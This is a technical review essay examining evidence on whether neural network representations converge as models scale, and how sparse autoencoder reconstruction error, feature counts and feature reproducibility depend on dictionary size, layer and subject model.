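The Aristotelian representation hypothesis is that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. As models become more capable, their representations increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement between models after calibration.

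The new hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, since two models with identical distances must have identical neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. Gröger and colleagues therefore describe their result as a refinement. Because a correlation of 0.45 isn't zero, the result shows that much of the global trend was an artefact, but it doesn't show that all of it was.

### Can calibration remove a real trend?

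Shi and colleagues argue that the correction can itself create the difference between CKA and mKNN. When the calibration repeats the search over layers, its threshold is likely set by the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the highest real score.

Suppose the best pair of layers has a CKA of 0.50 for a small language model and 0.55 for a large one, and chance CKA at those layers is 0.10 in both cases. The large model is more similar to the vision model, whether or not we allow for chance. Now suppose each language model also has a layer with a high effective dimension, where chance CKA is 0.20 in the small model and 0.40 in the large one. Using these values as thresholds gives calibrated scores of 0.375 for the small model and 0.25 for the large one, which reverses their order. With mKNN, only random noise could cause this reversal, because the chance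 score is the same at every layer.

Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models and 17 vision models. They measured each trend as the rank correlation between language model size and the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.

| Family | Range of sizes | Trend in raw CKA | Trend in calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56B–7.1B | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7B–30B | 0.68 | −0.85 |
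| OpenLLaMA | 3B–13B | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70M–6.9B | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In every family, the threshold changed with the highest chance score, as it should if the argument is correct. In Pythia, raw CKA rose by 0.024 with each doubling of parameters and the threshold rose by only 0.006, so the trend remained. In the other three families, the highest chance score rose at least as fast as raw CKA.

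When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

This seems right, but their explanation of the reversal may be incomplete. If the search over layers were the only problem, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result should have preserved the trend. Shi and colleagues predicted that it would for LLaMA-1, but the trend reversed again, to −0.88. They also tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and three models will be in perfect increasing order by chance one time in six.

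The comparisons at fixed layers also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling every vector to length 1. With clipping, the trends halfway through BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN, after subtracting the average chance score. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92. A few extreme values can therefore determine whether larger models appear to converge or diverge, even when measured by mKNN, the local measure that survived calibration.

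### Test sets with millions of images

All these trends come from small test sets. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with up to a million Wikipedia images and 15 million images from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. As the Wikipedia set grew from 1,024 images to a million, the share of images with the same nearest neighbour in a vision model and a language model fell about fiftyfold. A larger set can contain a closer neighbour for an image in each model, but the two neighbours usually differ. In the paper's examples, most of the matches that remained in the largest sets were near-duplicate images that the filter had missed.

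They ruled out several simple explanations. The pattern stayed the same when they chose the best layers again at each test-set size, and when they used other vision and language models. Captions of about 500 words raised the scores but did not prevent the fall. Two models of the same kind, the 3B and 13B versions of OpenLLaMA, also kept most of their agreement, with the same nearest neighbour for 59 to 62 per cent of captions at every test-set size.

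As the test set grew, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable only when Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the set. For a million images, that means comparing lists of 10,000 neighbours. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but not fine distinctions, and that full convergence would require both.

Shi and colleagues agree with the measurements but interpret the fall differently. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of 1,024 images but the closest 0.001 per cent of a million, so the larger test compares the models at much shorter distances. For example, a vision model and a language model might both separate dogs from everything else, but the vision model might group dogs by pose and the language model by breed. If the test set contains 11 dogs, each dog's ten nearest neighbours are the other ten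 dogs in both models, and the overlap among dogs is perfect. If it contains 10,000 dogs, the nearest neighbours differ between the same two models, and the overlap is close to zero.

Their own measurements used sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs from the COCO dataset. With ten neighbours, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 in the smallest set to 0.0085 in the largest, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of −0.57. Overlap between two vision models typically fell more slowly, with an exponent of −0.21, and overlap between two copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random starts hardly fell at all (−0.01). Overlap due to chance alone has an exponent of −1. When the neighbours made up the same share of the test set, lists of 10 and 100 neighbours gave overlaps within 4 per cent of each other.

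Shi and colleagues claim only that the change of distance explains at least part of the fall, and Koepke and colleagues also describe the larger sets as testing finer distinctions. They still disagree, mostly about what should count as local. The neighbourhoods in the Aristotelian hypothesis cover about 1 per cent of the inputs, which Koepke and colleagues consider coarse. They have a good argument, because pairs of language models match on fine distinctions under the same conditions. A large test set therefore does not make low overlap inevitable, and the difference between vision and language models is real.

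Some of the loss of overlap comes from the measure. mKNN assumes that each image has one correct caption. When Koepke and colleagues added more generated images for each caption in another dataset, overlap with ten neighbours fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. The extra images filled each other's lists of neighbours, although the broader arrangement was the same.

### Whether newer language models continue the trend

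Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend holds for newer models. They fitted a straight line relating benchmark performance to mKNN with the vision model DINOv2 for the 19 language models that Huh and colleagues had used, then used it to predict the alignment of 36 newer models. The table reports R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average, and negative for less accurate ones.

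| Benchmark | Original 19 models | Newer models | Newer base models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.27 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 | −1.34 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.80 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 | −3.16 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.34 | −1.75 | −5.11 |

On the four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, models stronger than the best original model were no better aligned with DINOv2. On the two benchmarks closest to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued, but only when base models and models with further training were analyzed together. Within either group alone, the trend line predicted alignment less accurately than the average did.

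Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with calibrated CKA and with representational similarity analysis (RSA), the rank correlation between two models' lists of all pairwise distances. The linear trend did not continue on any of the six benchmarks with either score. For CKA, the trend was already weak among the original models, with an R² between 0.05 and 0.32 (correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.6). Gröger and colleagues' figure of 0.45 lies within that range of correlations.

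A negative R² means that the straight line predicted the newer models' scores worse than their average would, which can happen without alignment falling if those scores are all similar. For GSM8K, Huh and colleagues had already described a curved relation, so a straight line was unlikely to predict it well. Koepke and colleagues changed only the language models. Alignment might have continued to rise if the vision models had improved too, though it levelled off even with the largest DINOv2 model.

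The original captions could also limit the scores, because a better language model can't extract details that a short caption leaves out. When Koepke and colleagues replaced the captions with increasingly detailed descriptions of the same images, RSA between vision and language models rose from 0.48 to 0.64 before levelling off at about 250 words. The plateau in newer models' scores is therefore good evidence against extrapolating the original trend to them, but weaker evidence that their representations have stopped converging.

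### Spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree connects all the inputs without loops, using links with the shortest possible total length. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You and colleagues, 2026) compares two models by the share of links their trees have in common. It treats the tree as a global structure because the tree has to connect every input, though it says no single link has to be long. Shi and colleagues summarize the paper's conclusion as convergence both locally, in sets of neighbours, and globally, in spanning trees.

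If this is right, the Aristotelian hypothesis is too narrow. But spanning trees contain a lot of local information. Every input's link to its nearest neighbour must be in the tree. If it were missing, adding it would create a loop, and we could then shorten the tree by removing a longer link from the same input. For four inputs at positions 0, 1, 5 and 7 on a line, the tree has three links. Two connect nearest neighbours (0 to 1 and 5 to 7), and only the link from 1 to 5 contains information about how the groups are arranged.

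In 136 pairs of vision and language models, Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links shared by two models' spanning trees were links between nearest neighbours. The number of other shared links was above chance in nearly all pairs, so the models share some structure beyond nearest neighbours. In the BLOOMZ family, however, the trend with model size in these other links was 0.57 and not statistically significant. The spanning-tree result therefore mostly repeats the mKNN result for a single neighbour and gives little independent support for global convergence.

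### Why broad agreement can be stronger than local agreement

Gröger and colleagues found that convergence is local, not global, while Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models share a broad arrangement but not the details. Language models also seem to be more similar in their whole arrangement than in individual neighbours. With detailed captions, the RSA between pairs of language models was 0.92 to 0.99. With the original captions, the nearest neighbour was the same in the two OpenLLaMA models only about 60 per cent of the time. These results appear to contradict Gröger and colleagues' Aristotelian hypothesis.

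Most of the conflict disappears once we separate how similar models' representations are from whether that similarity rises with capability, which is what Gröger and colleagues asked. CKA can be high without rising, and mKNN can be low but rise steadily, as it did in the original experiment. Levels also can't be compared directly across metrics, because an RSA of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.6 are on different scales.

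To make the scores comparable, Koepke and colleagues expressed each one as a percentage of the score between two vision models. On ImageNet photographs with long captions, the CKA between vision and language models was 83 to 92 per cent of the CKA between vision models, but for RSA the figure was 51 to 58 per cent.

CKA was higher because a few broad directions dominate it. For one vision model and one language model, Koepke and colleagues started with only the strongest directions of variation and gradually added the rest. The top three directions accounted for 80 per cent of the weight in CKA but only about 30 per cent of the variance in the activations. RSA between the models fell from 0.75 with only those three directions to 0.55 with every direction included. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models continued to agree when the weaker directions were included, so those directions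 weren't just noise.

Among images of the same category, agreement between vision and language models reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level for vision models. For the averages of whole categories, it was about 84 per cent. This result fits less well with the idea that the models differ mainly in their fine distinctions, because we'd then expect a larger gap within categories than between them.

It is also unclear why two models would share neighbours but differ in distances. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen when two idealized contrastive learners have different objectives. As their data increases, the order of all distances becomes the same in both models, but one model's distances are a stretched version of the other's. Real models don't follow this pattern. In the 136 pairs of vision and language models, allowing for any such stretch explained almost none of the mismatch that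 remained after a linear adjustment. The order of distances therefore also differs between these models, even though they share some neighbours.

More data doesn't guarantee convergence either. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, which are very simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs at each finite sample size met the criteria for similar distances, neighbours or CKA, because each network's random starting weights had a lasting effect on its distances. With the penalty, the pairs agreed reliably once they had at least 4,096 examples. Results for image classifiers were more mixed. Shi and colleagues had not predicted that, even without the penalty, all 96 pairs would agree on neighbours at the larger dataset size.

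### What similarity scores miss about individual features

Two models can have a perfect CKA score and still encode a feature in different directions. The CKA between the invented models A and B is 1, but a truth probe built for A performs at chance on B. At best, a high CKA supports the weak form of universality.

Two models can also have a CKA just below 1 when one lacks features that the other has. Suppose they share ten uncorrelated features, each with a variance of 1, and the larger model has one more. The extra feature is active on one input in a thousand, with a strength of 5, so its variance is about 0.025. The CKA between the models is then 0.99997. Only about one input in a test set of 1,024 would activate the feature. Under the quantization model, rare features like this are the ones that larger networks should add. A CKA close to 1 between a small and a large network is therefore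 compatible with both the quantization model and the superposition account.

Models with identical features can also get a low CKA score. Suppose two models have the same two uncorrelated features in the same directions. In one model, the first feature has variance 10 and the second has variance 1, and in the other the variances are reversed. Their CKA is (10 + 10)/101, or about 0.2. A probe could still read either feature from both models, and a catalogue of one model's features would be correct for the other.

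The similarity score also depends on the inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that representations depend on both the model and the test data, so differences between models are unlikely to fully explain alignment. For example, two models could look very similar on Wikipedia images and much less similar on computer code or medical scans.

A similarity score also does not identify what the shared structure represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence on similar internal structures does not establish this, because the models may have picked up the same spurious correlation. If photographs of cows usually include grass and captions about cows usually mention fields, a vision model and a language model could place the same examples close together because of the animal, the setting or both, and their mKNN would be the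 same in each case. To distinguish these cases, a researcher could test the models on cows indoors and on empty fields, or look for the individual features that bring the examples together.

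## How much of a larger model a sparse dictionary captures

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce candidates for the individual features that similarity scores miss, but they only approximate each activation vector, using a few latents. Researchers have measured the error in this approximation and how it depends on dictionary size, subject model size and layer.

### Training an SAE and measuring its error

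An SAE has an encoder, which calculates a strength for every latent, and a decoder, which multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used this version at OpenAI:

z = TopK(W_enc·(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec·z + b

Here x is the activation vector, b is a learned offset, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Training needs no labels and adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to minimize the squared distance between x and its reconstruction, x̂. Earlier SAEs had no fixed k and instead penalized the total strength of the latents, which kept most latents at zero but also made the active ones too weak.

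To get a comparable error, Gao and colleagues divided the average squared distance by what it would be if the SAE always output the average activation. A normalized error of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an error of 1 means it is no better than always using the average.

An SAE's error can fall without the SAE finding more features. Suppose the average activation is zero, and a model represents an input as (3, 4) by combining two features, one along each axis. If an SAE has one latent per axis and can activate only one at a time, its best reconstruction is (0, 4). The squared error is 9, compared with 25 for guessing the average, so the normalized error is 0.36. Adding a third latent in the direction (0.6, 0.8) reduces the error to zero, because the SAE can reconstruct the vector with that latent alone. But the new latent is a combination of two features that the dictionary already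 had. Gao and colleagues point out that an unlimited dictionary could have a latent close to every possible vector, which would give perfect reconstructions and reveal no structure.

A small reconstruction error can also make the subject model much worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute. A more common measure compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero, and the same SAE scores 98.2 per cent on it. Zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure.

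### The law for GPT-4's activations

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. For an SAE with n latents, k of them active at a time, the normalized error follows

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k·ln k + β_n·ln n + γ·ln k·ln n) + exp(ζ + η·ln k)

with α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. For any fixed k, this is a power law in n with a floor. The exponent is 0.017 + 0.042·ln k, and exp(ζ + η·ln k) is the floor.

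With 32 active latents, ln k is about 3.47 and the law simplifies to

L = 1.493·n^(−0.1626) + 0.199

An SAE with 131,072 latents has a predicted error of about 0.42, of which 0.220 is reducible and 0.199 is the floor. With 16.8 million latents, the predicted reducible error falls to 0.100 and the total to about 0.30. Making the dictionary 128 times larger therefore removes more than half of the reducible error, but the floor makes up two-thirds of the error that remains.

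The constants only make sense with natural logarithms, because base-10 logarithms would give errors of 0.83 and 0.74 for these two SAEs. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the exponent of Gao's law at 50 active latents as 0.181, which is also consistent with natural logarithms.

| Active latents | Exponent in dictionary size | Floor | Predicted error, 131,072 latents | Predicted error, 16.8 million latents |
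|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

Allowing more active latents lowers the error floor and makes larger dictionaries more useful. At 131,072 latents, going from 16 active latents to 128 reduces the error slightly more than making the dictionary 128 times larger would. But an explanation with 128 latents per token is harder to follow than one with 16. The law also stops holding when the number of active latents approaches the number of entries in the activation vector, because reconstruction then becomes trivial.

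With 32 active latents, halving the reducible error through dictionary size alone takes about 71 times as many latents. Increasing the dictionary from 16.8 million to 1.2 billion latents would therefore lower the total error from 0.30 to 0.25. Larger SAEs also need more training tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the number needed for convergence on GPT-4 grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. If the compute per token is proportional to n, a dictionary 128 times larger takes about 3,000 times as much compute to train.

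O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found similar exponents when they trained SAEs on an OpenAI embedding model's vectors for about 425,000 scientific abstracts. The exponent was between 0.12 and 0.18 and rose with the number of active latents, as in GPT-4. They tested only one embedding model, but the result suggests that the pattern is not limited to GPT-4.

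Gao and colleagues were not sure there should be a floor, but adding one made the curves fit much better. They suggest that part of the activations may be unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary can hardly compress. Zaher and colleagues recount that Gao's team tested this by training SAEs on random vectors with 768 entries, the same number as in GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small. At that rate, halving the error takes 33 million times as many latents. Such a slow decline would look like a floor over any range that researchers can test, so the fitted floor of 0.20 may be a very slowly falling error rather than a hard limit.

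### Larger subject models

Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on models of increasing size that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With 32 active latents, SAEs trained on larger models needed more latents in total to reach the same error, and their error fell with a smaller exponent as the dictionary grew.

Small differences in the exponent have large effects. If the exponent were 0.20 for a small model and 0.15 for a large one, halving the reducible error would take 32 times as many latents for the small model and about 100 times as many for the large one. With equally large dictionaries, an SAE therefore captures less of the larger model than of the smaller one, and the gap may widen as both dictionaries grow.

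The quantization model predicts that larger models have more features, which would explain this result. But with k fixed, an SAE may also capture less of a larger model because that model uses more features per token. Suppose a small model uses 50 equally strong, perpendicular features on each token, and each latent matches one feature. An SAE with 32 active latents then captures 64 per cent of the squared length of the activation vector. If a larger model uses 100 such features per token, the SAE captures 32 per cent, even if both models have the same total set of features. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many features each model uses per token, which the experiment doesn't measure.

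### Which concepts a dictionary finds

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) showed early on that SAEs could be trained on a commercial language model, Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Gao and colleagues, one of its SAEs had 34 million latents, but only 12 million were alive. A latent is dead if it hasn't activated on any of the last 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents could die without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7 per cent in their 16-million-latent SAE, partly by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Their SAE therefore had more live latents than Anthropic's, though its dictionary was about half the size.

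According to Michaud and colleagues' 2025 work on SAE scaling, the Anthropic study also found that SAEs learn concepts approximately in order of how often they occur in the data. This gives a rough idea of how large a dictionary must be to find a rare concept. Concept frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which frequency is proportional to 1/rank. If an SAE with N latents learns the N most common concepts, finding a concept that is ten times rarer takes a dictionary about ten times larger. If frequencies fell faster, in proportion to rank^(−1.5), the dictionary would need to be 4.6 times larger.

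A missing latent is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a concept, especially a rare one. The dictionary may simply be too small.

Some direct evidence suggests that larger dictionaries capture more of the features researchers look for. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment, and looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer to each. In GPT-2 small, the best latents generally predicted the answers better as the dictionary grew. Gao and colleagues warn that this test assumes we already know which features are natural. Extra latents may also split a broad feature into narrower ones.

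### When latents pile up on common features

A feature with several dimensions, such as the circle that represents the days of the week in some language models, needs more than one latent. Michaud and colleagues call these features manifolds. They trained small SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle and found that an SAE with more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs, with different latents active on different arcs. The loss kept falling slightly until the SAE used dozens of latents for the circle.

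This could be a problem for large dictionaries. If an SAE can always reduce its loss a little by dividing up a common manifold more finely, it may do so instead of learning rare features. Michaud and colleagues worked out when this happens by adapting a model that Brill (2024) had developed for the scaling of neural networks. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency p_i proportional to i^−(1+α), and that using n_i latents for it reduces its loss to n_i^(−β). The best SAE with N latents chooses the n_i so as to minimize

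Σᵢ p_i·n_i^(−β), where Σᵢ n_i = N

At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another brings no gain, so the last latent assigned to each feature must bring the same benefit. That benefit is proportional to p_i·n_i^−(1+β), so n_i is proportional to i^(−r), where r = (1+α)/(1+β).

If r is greater than 1, which means that α is greater than β, the sum of i^(−r) over all features is finite, so the most common features take up a fixed share of the latents no matter how large the dictionary becomes. If r is less than 1, the sum keeps growing, and common features take up a shrinking share.

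| Condition | Loss is proportional to | Number of features found is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| α < β | N^(−α) | N |
| β < α | N^(−β) | N^((1+β)/(1+α)) |

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, the most common feature alone takes up about 30 per cent of a very large dictionary, and a dictionary 100 times larger finds only about 29 times as many features. A single manifold can be enough to limit how many features an SAE finds. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed only one latent. With β far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

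The loss follows a power law under either condition, so the smooth curve for GPT-4 is consistent with both. In this model, the exponent of 0.16 that Gao and colleagues found with 32 active latents could be either α, in which case a larger dictionary finds proportionally more features, or β, in which case the latents are accumulating on the same features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open which condition holds for real SAEs, because they don't know how often real features occur or what shapes real manifolds have. They give a reason for optimism, though. When the points in their experiments varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction, the loss stopped falling after a few latents, and the SAEs did not divide up the manifold. Real features may well vary in strength in the same way. The model assumes that features occupy perpendicular subspaces, which is impossible if a layer has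 more features than dimensions, so it leaves out the interference between features that affects SAEs in practice.

### Why layers differ

Gao's law describes a single layer. Zaher and colleagues measured the exponents at all 68 layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 844 publicly released SAEs. With 50 active latents, the exponent was high near the input, fell to a low in the middle layers and rose to a peak about five-sixths of the way through the model. The peak was within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues had measured at the same relative depth in GPT-4. If GPT-4 has a similar profile, its middle layers would benefit less from larger dictionaries than Gao's law suggests.

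Most of the Gemma layers had SAEs of only two dictionary sizes, so their exponents are just slopes between two points. Three layers in each model had enough sizes to fit a floor. In the 2B model, the exponents at these layers ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 without a floor, but were all between 0.38 and 0.40 with one. The layers apparently differed in how much error remained, not in how quickly the rest fell. Leaving out the floor had the same effect on the invented error curve in the opening section.

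Zaher and colleagues attribute the differences to the intrinsic dimension and curvature of the shape that a layer's activations form. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which activations vary around a typical point. At the layers that had SAEs of several dictionary sizes, it was only about 15 to 26, although the activation vectors have thousands of entries. Curvature is how far the activations depart from a flat surface. An SAE's active latents can only reach points in a flat subspace, so they fit a curved surface well near one point and worse further away.

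Across the 42 layers of the 9B model, curvature alone explained 93 per cent of the variation in the exponent. It also predicted the exponents at layers left out of the fit better than formulas based on depth. A similar rule fitted to the layers of one Gemma model predicted the slopes in the other with an R² above 0.92. This is one of the more encouraging results for inferring a larger model's behaviour from a smaller one, though it concerns how hard the layers are to reconstruct, not which features they contain.

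Layers with higher curvature also tended to have a higher intrinsic dimension, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces on which the two varied independently. A surface with d dimensions can bend in up to d(d+1)/2 directions besides the d that lie along it. A seven-dimensional surface can therefore involve up to 35 directions in total, slightly too many for the 32 active latents in the experiment. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82 per cent of the variation in how fast the error fell, and curvature alone explained 9 per cent. For the error that remained at the largest dictionary size, curvature explained 51 per cent and dimension 23 per cent. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

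Zaher and colleagues argue that curvature leaves an error that no number of additional latents can remove. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' point that an unlimited dictionary could place a latent next to every vector. In their conclusion, Zaher and colleagues claim only that extra latents reduce this error slowly over the range of sizes they can train, which the experiments support. Insufficient training may also contribute to the error floors in the Gemma models. The largest dictionaries were the furthest from convergence, and in the first two layers of the 9B model, the larger dictionary reconstructed the activations worse than the smaller one.

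### Counting features in models of different sizes

A more direct approach is to count the features that an SAE finds in each model. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did this for four models, and the count rose from 433 in the smallest to 14,022 in the largest. Its SAE covers several layers and, for each token, reads the layer whose activations appear to matter most for predicting the next token.

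| Subject model | Entries per vector | Latents | Active latents | Features counted | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 7,168 | 32 | 433 | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 16,384 | 64 | 5,319 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 28,672 | 128 | 13,229 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 128 | 14,022 | 43% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that larger models contain more separable factors, but their comparison is too confounded to show this. The two largest models had bigger dictionaries and more active latents than the smaller ones, and the models come from two families. Much of the increase occurs between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, where the number of factors rises twelvefold while model size about doubles. Within the Llama family, the number rises 2.6-fold for a model about eight times as large, and the dictionary also doubles in size. Within the Qwen family,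 it rises 31-fold for a model about 14 times as large.

The counting rule may also favour larger models. A latent counts as an interpretable feature if its strength exceeds 15 in at least four contexts. Zeng and colleagues rescale each activation vector so that its squared length equals its number of entries. If the latents' directions have length 1, a strength of 15 contributes a squared length of 225, which is 25 per cent of the total in Qwen2.5-0.5B but only 5.5 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. But the SAEs for larger models also divide each vector among more latents, which should make each latent's strength smaller, so the net effect is unclear. The threshold evidently matters, because 99.9 per cent of the latents for Qwen2.5-0.5B activated at least once but only 6 per cent passed the test.

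Even within one model, the number of features found depends heavily on the method. On Llama-3.2-1B, ScopeSAE produced 5,319 features, while an ordinary SAE with the same number of latents, trained on one layer, produced 2,916 by the same counting rule. Each count depends on the SAE and the counting rule used, so it shouldn't be read as the number of features the model has.

### Models trained with a fixed list of concepts

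An SAE learns its dictionary from a model that is already trained. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (August 2026) describes models that the company trains from the start to use a fixed list of more than 33,000 concepts. The technical report behind it, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), explains the design.

Guide Labs first labels passages of the training text with the concepts they contain. It then inserts a concept module between the model's last layer and its output. The module writes the activation vector as

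h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

where k̂ is a sum of directions for concepts on the list, û is a sum of directions for concepts that the model discovers by itself, and ε is whatever is left over. The next step is linear, so the score for each possible output token is the sum of three contributions, one from each part. During training, the model learns to predict text and detect the labelled concepts, while keeping ε small and the information in k̂ and û distinct.

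The company trained two kinds of language model this way, one that predicts the next token and one that fills in masked tokens. For each kind, it chose four computing budgets and trained models of four to six sizes at each budget, giving the smaller models more text. This design makes it possible to estimate the effects of model size and data separately. Guide Labs then fitted

m(P, D) = e ± (A_P·P^(−α) + A_D·D^(−β))

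to each of four measures, where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and e is the value that the measure approaches with scale. The sign is plus for measures that fall with scale and minus for those that rise.

| Measure | What it tests | Main influence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Whether the module detects the labelled concepts in new text | Model size |
| Concept independence loss | How much linear overlap there is between k̂ and û | Model size |
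| Known concept alignment | Whether the output tokens a concept promotes match its label, as rated by a language model | Training data |
| Concept contribution | How much of the output scores comes from k̂ and û, compared with ε | Not singled out |

All four measures improved with computing power. A law based on computing power alone had an R² between 0.49 and 0.75, and the joint law had an R² between 0.62 and 0.94. The joint law may fit better partly because it has two extra constants. A better test is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Guide Labs trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Three of its four measures were close to the forecasts from much smaller models, and the fourth, concept independence, was better than forecast.

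These are the company's own results, and they concern an interface built into its own models. They don't show that ordinary language models become easier to interpret as they grow. Three of the measures are close to what training directly optimizes, so their improvement with scale resembles the usual decline in a model's loss. Known concept alignment is more informative because no part of the training loss directly rewards it.

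A high score for concept contribution can be misleading because the measure adds up the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs. If k̂ adds 6 to a token's score, û subtracts 5 and ε adds 1, the concept contribution is 11/12, or 92 per cent. But k̂ and û together change the score by only 1, the same amount as ε. The measure also includes all of the discovered concepts in û, whether or not a person can make sense of them.

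The effect of model size may partly reflect the fixed list of concepts. The concept module accounts for about 89 per cent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, but about 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. Guide Labs suggests that larger representations have more room for a large vocabulary of concepts, which would fit the superposition account. The 33,000 concept directions must overlap in any space with fewer dimensions than that, so a wider model would have an advantage even though, according to the technical report, the module avoids superposition by giving every concept its own direction.

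Guide Labs' findings don't conflict with Gao and colleagues' results, although Guide Labs presents them as contrary to the expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. Gao's team found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reconstruct what they have learned. Guide Labs kept the list of concepts the same and measured how well each model learned to use it. A larger model could do better on all four measures and still learn many more features outside the list, because it has room for them.

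## Repeat runs that test whether the same features return

An SAE can reconstruct a model's activations well using latents that a second SAE would not learn. To see how often this happens, researchers keep the subject model fixed and train another SAE on the same layer, changing only the random seed (which sets the SAE's starting weights), the dictionary size or the training text. Since the subject model is the same, any difference between the two dictionaries comes from the SAEs. A difference between small and large models is evidence of an effect of scale only if it is larger than the difference between these repeat runs.

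### Matching latents from two runs

An SAE's latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Researchers usually compare latents by the cosine between their decoder directions and count two as the same feature if the cosine is at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less. Chance matches are very unlikely at this threshold, because for a random direction in 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 other random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.15.

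The simplest method matches each latent to its nearest counterpart, but one latent can then be the match for several others. Suppose run A has latents at 30 and 80 degrees in a plane, and run B has latents at 0 and 50 degrees. The latent at 50 degrees is the nearest match for both of A's latents. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity. Here it pairs 30 with 0 and 80 with 50, for a total of 1.73, compared with 1.11 for the other matching.

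The choice of method makes little difference in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two methods produced sets of matched latents that overlapped by about 98 per cent.

### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter rule. They matched latents once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent.

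Llama's dictionary was also four times as large, and increasing the dictionary size within Pythia-160M reduced the overlap. The lower figure for Llama therefore doesn't show that larger models have less stable features.

Paulo and Belrose then compared nine runs on Pythia-160M. About 35 per cent of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent independently had a 42 per cent chance of returning in each other run, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight. Some latents must therefore return reliably while others hardly ever do.

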